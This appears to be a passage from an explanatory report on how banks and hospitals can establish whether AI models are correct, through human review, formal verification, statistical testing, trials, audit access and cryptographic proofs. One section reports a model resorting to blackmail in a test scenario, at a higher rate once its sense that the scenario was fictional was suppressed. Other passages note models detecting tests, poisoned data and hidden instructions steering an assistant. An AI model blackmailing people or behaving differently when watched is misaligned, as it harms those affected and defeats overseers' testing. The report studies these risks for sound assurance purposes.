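The table is not a fair comparison of the methods, though. Outsiders could not read the sepsis model, so they could not find its faults that way. A developer who reads her own model and deletes a bad term leaves no public record. Above all, the table leaves out faults that nobody has found. Comparing outputs with outcomes can reveal a fault only if someone records the outcome, so a model that wrongly refused loans to thousands of applicants who would have repaid might never appear in such a table.

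### Supervisors' doubts about human review

Many rules depend on a person to catch a model's errors. In 2026, some supervisors began to question whether human review can catch them.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the problem in *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech to a European Central Bank forum. According to Reuters (Seers, 2026), she said that the Bank's frameworks had not anticipated autonomous agents, and that having a person in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". She also signalled that AI might need its own rules, although the Bank had insisted for years that existing ones were enough. A month earlier, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) had reported similar doubts among executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial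 regulation internationally. The executives suggested that it was more important for firms to keep overall accountability.

Industry experts had told the Bank much the same. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of its AI advisory group note that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents. Participants in the Bank's February roundtables also challenged human review, and thought the traditional emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings was not tenable for increasingly complex models, according to a summary by the Bank of England (2026). These are the participants' views rather than the Bank's, and firms would have less to do if the Bank agreed.

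The supervisors worry mainly about the number of decisions. If an agent makes 50,000 payments a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the bank needs about 104 people working eight-hour days. Hiring enough reviewers would solve that problem, but not the one seen in the experiments, where Jabbour's clinicians had only a handful of cases and still followed a biased model.

Reviewing fewer cases more carefully might help with both. A bank could let most payments through and send staff only the unusual ones, with a note of what is unusual about each, as in the fourth apartment experiment. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the model's. That seemed to help in the third experiment, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not randomly vary the order. Neither step helps with a faulty decision that looks routine, such as a refusal based on a pattern that affects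 thousands of ordinary applicants.

A bank can also test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their queue and counting how many they stop. If they stop 30%, the bank should plan for 70% of real errors to reach its customers.

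## Can correctness be established without understanding the model?

If reviewers miss most of the errors planted to test them, a bank can't rely on them much to catch real ones. Some people argue that an institution can rely on the model's test results instead, without anyone understanding how the model works. How much assurance an institution can get without that understanding depends on the task. For some tasks, a program can check every answer or prove that the model always has a certain property. For most decisions about loans and patients, the institution has only statistics on how often the model was right.

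### Checking each answer

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Even experts struggle to read some of them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

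People can use a proof checker such as Lean to confirm a result like this without following the argument. A person or another program first rewrites the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps under a fixed set of rules. For example, it would accept "Ann has arrears" as following from "every refused applicant has arrears" and "Ann was refused", but it would reject "Ann has a low income". If Lean accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

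Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI accepts that some of the others could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error.

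Without a formal version, mathematicians have to read the proof. When OpenAI published an earlier model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it warned that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Formal checking can be quick by comparison. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and that formalisation and verification took another 17.

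Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a bank wants to prove that its lending rule never leaves a borrower with debt payments above her income. Its programmer writes both amounts as natural numbers and proves that income minus payments is never below zero. Lean would accept this proof for any lending rule, because no natural number is below zero. A reviewer can find this mistake by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. The reviewer should also check the axioms, since an author can add one that makes the theorem trivial.

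A bank can check some of its outputs one by one in a similar way. A simple program can confirm that a repayment schedule adds up to the loan plus interest, or that accounts reconciled by a language model match the totals on the statements. But no program can confirm a prediction of default on the day the bank makes it, because nothing on an application form shows for certain whether the applicant will repay.

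### Proving something about the whole model

A bank that can't check individual predictions may still be able to prove that its model never makes a certain kind of mistake. The usual example is monotonicity, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines as f(x) ≥ f(x′) for every pair of inputs where x > x′. For a credit score, this could mean a higher income never lowers the score if everything else stays the same. Nobody can test every pair of applicants, but a verification program can cover them all at once by calculating bounds.

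Take an invented network with two units, where x is income and d is debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds:

score = 50 + 4 × ReLU(x − d) − 3 × ReLU(x − 6)

ReLU stands for the non-linear step that turns negative totals into zero. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 10 and debts from 0 to 5. The last term looks worrying because it takes points away from people who earn more than £60,000. A program can prove that the score never falls as income rises:

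1. It calculates bounds for each unit's total. x − d is between −5 and 10, and x − 6 is between −6 and 4, so each unit could be on (above zero) or off.
2. It uses these to bound the effect of an extra £10,000 of income. The first unit adds 4 points if it is on, and the second takes away 3 if it is on. The effect is therefore somewhere between −3 and +4.
3. A lower bound of −3 proves nothing, so the program splits the problem at an income of 6.
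4. Below 6, the second unit is off, so the effect is at least 0. Above 6, x − d is always positive because debt is at most 5. Both units are on, and the effect is 4 − 3 = +1.

The score can't fall in either part, and it doesn't jump where they meet, so the proof covers every applicant in the range. The −3 came from having the second unit on and the first one off, which never happens. In a deeper network, the program uses each layer's bounds to calculate the next layer's. The bounds usually get looser with each layer, so the program has to split the problem more often. It may also find a real counterexample, meaning two applicants for whom the property fails.

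Developers can build this check into training. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes penalising a network for breaking the rule and raising the penalty until the network passes verification. A simpler method is to forbid negative weights, but that would exclude the network above, which obeys the rule despite having one. For the loan model with 500 trees, the bank could require that each tree never lower its score when income rises, so their total would obey the rule too.

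### How large a network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools still combine bounds with splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change.

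A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. Three tools settled all 186 problems about small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with about 13,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the problems on one set of image classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters, but only 38 of 60 in a set chosen to be hard. Seven tools settled every problem about networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Some of those problems concerned monotonicity, but only near particular sensor readings, whereas a bank would want a proof that covers all its applicants.

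It may therefore be possible to verify a credit-scoring network with a few dozen inputs, but not a large language model. The competition's two small image-classifying transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and GPT-3 has more than two million times as many. A language model that reads bank statements also has no single income input that a verifier could raise.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe no method can solve every case of such a problem quickly. Larger computers may therefore not be enough to check some networks, though others can still be easy to check.

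Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition's organisers rejected one of α,β-CROWN's answers and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they may miss a false proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. As a long-term goal, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics. A bank could then rely on a verifier without understanding either the verifier or the model. This may soon matter, because Vibecheck, which came second, was written largely by a language model.

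### Choosing the right property

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) gives an example from credit scoring, using a type of readable network that *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) proposed for regulated lending. The network's inputs include the number of payments an applicant has made 30–59 days late, 60–89 days late, and later than that. Its predicted risk never fell when any one of these numbers rose.

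A borrower with one late payment of each kind has the record (1, 1, 1). If she delays the 30–59-day payment by another month, her record becomes (0, 2, 1), and the network gives her a better score even though it satisfies the rule for each input. The bank also needs a rule that a longer delay must count against her at least as much as a shorter one. Adding this rule did not significantly change accuracy on the paper's data.

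The property being verified can also be factually wrong. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* suggests, with the caveat that its author is not a physician, that a model's estimate of surgical risk should never fall as a patient's age rises. But newborns face higher surgical risk than older children, so a model that satisfied this property would misestimate the risk for at least one of the two groups.

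Fairness is harder to specify. A bank could prove that changing the applicant's sex never changes the score, but the proof is trivial if sex is not an input, and other inputs may stand in for it. Wurm also covers counterfactual fairness, which requires that the score would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to another group. To specify this, the bank must decide what else about her, such as her income, would also have been different, and people disagree about that. Equal refusal rates across groups depend on who applies, so no proof about the model alone can guarantee them.

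A correct model would predict default for exactly those borrowers who will default. The bank could write this condition as a formula only if it already knew who they were.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a share p of all cases, and a hospital tests it on n independent ones. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record is very unlikely, so the hospital can rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is where

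(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a hospital that finds no failures in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. Ten scans from each of 3,000 patients would be weaker evidence than 30,000 scans from different people, because scans of the same patient are not independent.

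The rule quickly becomes impractical when failures are rare. If an agent makes 50,000 payments a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means five bad payments a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, the bank would have to check 30 million payments, or 600 days' worth, and find no failures.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software that lives depend on, such as an aircraft's flight controls. A typical requirement was fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

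Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the programs fail independently would take a similar amount of testing. The same objection applies to a bank that uses one model to check another. Two models that each miss one fraud in 1,000 will together miss one in a million only if their mistakes are independent.

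### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict how much it will lose on a loan after a default. The lender takes 99 defaulted loans that it did not use in training, measures the model's error on each and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest is £1,800 and the model predicts a loss of £5,000 on a new loan, the range is £3,200 to £6,800.

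The range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true loss. This relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 old loans and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With n old cases and an accepted error rate of α, the lender uses the error whose rank is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

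This argument does not depend on how the model works or how good it is, though a bad model gives wider ranges. NNV, a verifier that Ladner and colleagues include, uses conformal prediction on networks too large for its exact methods, but the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic.

The 90% is an average over borrowers. If 80% of them are employees and the rest are self-employed, the ranges could be right for 95% of employees but only 70% of the self-employed, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The method also helps less with yes-or-no questions. For a borderline applicant, the answer may be "repays or defaults", which is certain to be right, so the lender learns only that the case is uncertain and could send it to a loan officer.

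### When the test differs from use

The rule of three and conformal prediction both assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose the loan model makes no mistakes on 30,000 branch applications but mishandles 5% of online ones because of the blank telephone field. Once a fifth of applications arrive online, it fails in 1% of all cases, a hundred times the bound the bank calculated. Testing more branch applications would not have revealed the online errors.

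A language model can create a similar gap if it detects that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 did not resort to blackmail in any of 180 runs of the blackmail experiment, which by the rule of three put its blackmail rate below 1.7%. The rate was 7% once the researchers removed the model's internal signs that the scenario was fictional. The bound therefore held only for situations that the model represents as fictional, and more runs of the same scenario would have tightened it without extending it to other situations.

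Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell test transcripts from real ones, though less well than people could. A bank can reduce this problem by running a model on live applications without acting on its outputs, because the inputs are then real. This is harder with an agent that sends payments, because the bank has to block or simulate the payments, and the agent may detect this.

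The test set may also be wrong. If 1% of the diagnoses in a hospital's test set are mistaken, a network that is always right will score 99%, while one that has learned the same mistakes will score 100%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. A test set can also measure the wrong thing. The algorithm that chose patients for extra care would have passed a test against their recorded costs, but that test would not have shown whether it chose the patients who most needed care.

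Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, accepts 7,000 and sees 280 of those borrowers default. Outcomes analysis can count the 280 defaults, but anywhere from 0 to 3,000 of the refused applicants might have repaid. The model's predictions were therefore wrong for somewhere between 2.8% and 32.8% of applicants. Collecting more data on accepted borrowers does not narrow that range.

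The bank could find out roughly how many good borrowers it turns away by lending to 300 of the refused applicants, chosen at random. If 210 repay, it can estimate that about 70% of the refused group would have repaid, give or take 5 percentage points. The bank would bear the losses on the other 90 loans. Refusing the group might still make commercial sense, since losses from a 30% default rate could exceed the interest the bank earns.

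### The MASAI trial

Medicine has a strong example of a test that avoids most of these problems. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women in Sweden's public breast screening programme to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, a neural network called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists could also use the software to help decide.

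Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the other group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this difference just missed statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Later results were better. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people screened, compared with 5.0 without AI, and had 44% less reading to do. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. But most of the extra ones were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

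The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, and found 12% fewer in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had designed this part of the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Counting interval cancers reveals many of the cases that screening missed, because a woman whose cancer the radiologist overlooks usually finds out eventually. A lender has no comparable way to learn that an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

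Nobody had to understand Transpara's computation to get these results. The trial used real patients in an ordinary screening programme rather than old scans or staged cases. But it tested radiologists and software together, so it is not evidence that the software could work alone. It also provides little evidence about very rare failures. A type of cancer that affects one woman in 40,000 would have appeared about once in each group at the interim stage.

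MASAI's results also come from only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Because the score determines how many radiologists read a scan, a hospital that updates the software also changes who gets a second reading. Before switching, it could run both versions on its own past scans and have radiologists review those whose scores change.

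## Can the institution get the access that inspection needs?

A hospital can compare two versions of Transpara on its own scans only if the vendor lets it run both. A validator needs a network's weights to suppress one of its features, and she can't read even a short points table if its owner keeps it secret. A bank or hospital may therefore be unable to inspect a model it relies on, even if the model is easy to inspect in principle.

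Suppose the bank had bought its 500 trees instead of building them. The vendor returns a score for each application and supplies a 30-page description, but doesn't share the trees or the loan records it trained them on. If the vendor accepts test applications, the validator can leave the telephone field blank and see how much the score changes. But she can't find out that branch staff used to skip the field unless someone at the vendor knows and tells her.

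### What each level of access allows

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort access by what an auditor can see and do. The table lists their main levels.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black box) | Outputs for any inputs she chooses | Test sets, paired applications, attacks by trial and error |
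| Output probabilities (a form of grey box) | How likely the model was to give each answer | Attacks and comparisons guided by small shifts in probability |
| Weights and activations (white box) | The whole model, including the ability to train it further | Gradients, reading of internal features, searches for hidden abilities |
| Records ("outside the box") | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Checks on data and design choices, and better-aimed tests |

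An auditor who can only query a model can still use LIME, Kernel SHAP, counterfactuals and paired applications. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this level of access, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. The results match only if the vendor gives the auditor the same model it gives its customers. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor with queries alone finds only the faults her inputs trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

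Access to output probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs an auditor needs. Suppose a language model approves an application 52% of the time, but approves the same application 50% of the time when the applicant belongs to another religious group. If the auditor sees only "approve" or "refuse", she needs about 5,000 runs of each version for the two-point gap to be twice its standard error. The standard error is then √(0.5/5,000), or one percentage point. If the model answers in one word and the vendor shares the probabilities, one run of each version gives her both figures. She would need more runs if the model wrote out its reasoning first, because the probability would then depend on what it wrote.

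If the validator had the trees themselves, she could search the file in seconds for every split that uses the telephone field. If she found none, she would know that the model ignores the field, which no practical number of queries could fully establish. Neural networks don't allow such a simple search, but Casper and colleagues describe a weaker equivalent. To check whether a chatbot panders to users' politics, an auditor can train a classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones using the chatbot's activations. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably can't treat the two groups differently. A bank could run the same test for marital status, though the classifier might fail only because it was too weak.

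Records can reveal faults that weights don't, such as when an algorithm that chose patients for extra care used cost as a stand-in for need.

Vendors say that deeper access could expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run almost any analysis on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or can work at the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already work under similar conditions. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that people can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. They still think developers can manage most of the risk with the safeguards other industries use.

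Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate parts of access. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A validator with full access for four days might well learn less than one who could only send queries but had three months.

A bank can avoid part of the problem by choosing a model with published weights, which it can study and keep unchanged for as long as it likes. It may still know little about the training data, and it may have to accept a less capable model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies becoming more secretive as competition grows, while the developers of models such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek have released at least some details.

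### What supervisors expect of a bought model

Bank supervisors agree that a vendor's secrecy doesn't relieve a bank of its duties, but they disagree about what the bank should do. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partners accept that a bank might not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology, and say that the principles of model risk management still apply. They describe sound practice as understanding a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and checking its results over time, but they don't explain how a bank can understand data the vendor withholds.

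The 2011 guidance was more practical on this point. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it recognised that banks might have to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and measuring how much the output changes. A bank can still do both under the new guidance, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says has "streamlined" expectations for validating vendor models.

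The 2021 guidance from Japan's Financial Services Agency has a separate principle for vendor products. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the agency accepts that validation may have to rest on the best available information. By contrast, the *Model Management Standards* of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates rule out any bought model that the buying bank doesn't fully understand. In February 2026 the central bank also issued AI guidelines that make boards and senior managers accountable for AI systems, according to The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* (2026).

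If the bank that bought the 500-tree model were in the United States, its validator could test how the score responds to each input, compare the model with a simple scorecard and record what she couldn't examine. In Japan, she could do much the same and accept the 30-page description as the best information available. In the United Arab Emirates, the bank would have to get more information from the vendor or buy another model.

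The Emirati rule gives banks bargaining power, because a vendor that reveals too little loses the sale. But if "fully understood" means that someone can follow the computation, no bank could use a large language model, even if the vendor published every weight. The Japanese rule is easier to meet but gives vendors less reason to disclose anything. A supervisor could combine the two by listing the minimum information a bank must obtain for each risk tier, such as the model's target, the source of its training data and its error rates for different groups. The bank could then use the best available evidence for everything else.

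Many firms would fail the Emirati test, since about half of those in the Bank of England's 2024 survey only partly understood the AI they used. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that firms generally lack the money and computing power to build their own language models, so the spread of generative AI has probably made the problem worse.

### When the vendor changes the model

Even a thorough validation covers only the version the validator tested. The National Law Review's account of the OCC's November 2026 framework points out that vendors may modify an underlying model without changing the bank's contract. It suggests that banks negotiate notice of material changes, audit rights and the vendor's cooperation with investigations. Mayer Brown similarly advises banks to require vendors to provide and update the information the banks need for their model inventories. A large bank may get these terms,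 but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

The parties also need to agree on what counts as a change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider this unclear for AI models, some of which update automatically as they receive new data. New weights are an obvious change, but a vendor might not think to report a new safety filter or a revised hidden instruction, even though either could change a language model's recommendations.

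A bank can look for unannounced changes by sending the same applications to the vendor every night. If an update changes the decision in a share q of cases, n fixed applications will reveal it with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 1,000 applications, the bank has a 99.3% chance of noticing an update that changes 1 decision in 200, but only a 9.5% chance if the update changes 1 in 10,000. The fixed applications also have to include the kinds of cases the update affects. If they all came from branches, the bank might miss a new fault in online applications. With a language model, whose answers vary from run to run, the bank would have to compare approval rates over many runs instead of single decisions.

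Unannounced updates also make it harder to investigate past decisions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial advice firm whose assistant, built on a vendor's language model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a false document in the assistant's database, a malicious instruction hidden in a message, weak controls on the assistant's tools or an update to the model.

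The firm has its own logs, prompts and database, so it can look for the false document or the hidden instruction. Only the vendor can examine the training data, so the vendor has the best evidence about whether it was at fault. An outside regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to guess at the cause from the assistant's behaviour, and may find that the vendor has since replaced the model. To get an independent answer, a regulator needs the power to demand the vendor's evidence, and the vendor must have kept the old version of the model.

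### Inspectors who might look on the bank's behalf

A bank that can't get access to a model may not be able to rely on the EU AI Office to inspect it instead. The Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, and it has been able to enforce the AI Act against their developers since August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code. But its evaluations concern the developer's duties under the Act and risks on a European scale, so it has no particular reason to check how a model reads loan applicants' bank statements.

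The EU's code of practice for these developers may help a bank more directly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that it includes a form listing the information developers need to share about a model. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't define the term. They suggest that the code's three standards of appropriate access correspond to queries with minimal information, limited internal access with substantial information, and full access with comprehensive information.

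Private auditors may examine developers more broadly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They define four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor sees and how much she must take on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and they say the top two are not yet feasible. Most outside assessments today use only public information and public products.

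Some findings would matter to every bank that uses the audited model. If an auditor found that the developer changed models without telling customers, the banks would know to run their nightly checks. If she found that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the banks should put less weight on their own tests. But a bank can't learn whether the model marks down divorced applicants from a finding that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. The bank also adds its own instructions, documents and cut-off for refusing applicants, which the auditor has not seen.

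The same limit applies to auditors working under the 2026 laws in Illinois and California, and to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. Their reports could support a bank's validation only to the extent that they covered the model version the bank uses and a task like the bank's own. The reports would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

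Banks might do better to hire their own inspector. SR 26-2 allows outside parties to validate vendor products if the bank oversees their work. Several banks that use the same credit model could jointly pay one validator to examine it at the vendor's premises. The validator would have full access to the weights and records, and would run a sample of each bank's applications through the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect vendors to be reluctant to explain their models to independent validators, but one inspection for 20 customers would be less trouble for the vendor than 20 separate inspections. Each bank would still have to compare the model's predictions with what its own borrowers did.

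### Proving which model produced an output

Suppose the validator has examined the trees at the vendor's premises and approved them. The bank still has only the vendor's word that it runs those trees when it scores an applicant. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the lack of a way to confirm which version a customer is using among the open problems in investigating AI systems. A zero-knowledge proof could fill that gap, because it lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In simplified form, it works like this:

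1. When the validator approves the model, the vendor publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the vendor can't in practice find different weights that match it.
2. For each application, the vendor writes out the model's calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications, with the result of each.
3. The vendor turns the list into two polynomials that are identical if every step is correct and uses the committed weights, but differ if any step is wrong. It commits to these as well.
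4. The bank's software then picks a random value and checks that both polynomials give the same result there.
5. The vendor mixes random numbers into the calculation so that its answers reveal nothing about the weights.

One random check is enough because different polynomials rarely agree. For example, x² and 3x − 2 are equal only when x is 1 or 2. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d values. If d is a million and the bank picks from about 10⁷⁶ possible values, the probability that a false calculation passes is at most 10⁶ / 10⁷⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁰.

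The bank can check a proof quickly, but the vendor needs far more computing to produce one than to run the model. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported a method that took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, 10,000 loan decisions would take 2,500 hours. Charnock and colleagues think such tools will probably have to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

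The bank could reduce the proving time by requesting proofs for a random sample of decisions after the vendor has returned the scores. If the vendor had used a different model for 5% of applicants, requesting 100 proofs would expose the switch with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Those proofs would take 25 hours instead of 2,500, but the vendor would have to keep every application until the bank had chosen its sample.

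A valid proof shows only that the approved model turned this application into this score. If the model's trees give a better score to applicants who leave the telephone field blank, the proof for such an applicant is still valid. The proof also doesn't show that the applicant reported her true income or that she will repay.

Vendors can use the same technique to prove other facts. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues described in 2024 how a developer could calculate an agreed property of a secret model or its training data and prove the result correct. They tested the method on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. A vendor might prove that its committed model ranked 80% of pairs correctly on a bank's past loans, which would establish its accuracy on those loans but not on future ones. It might also prove how many splits in the 500 trees use the telephone field, without showing the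 bank any of the trees.
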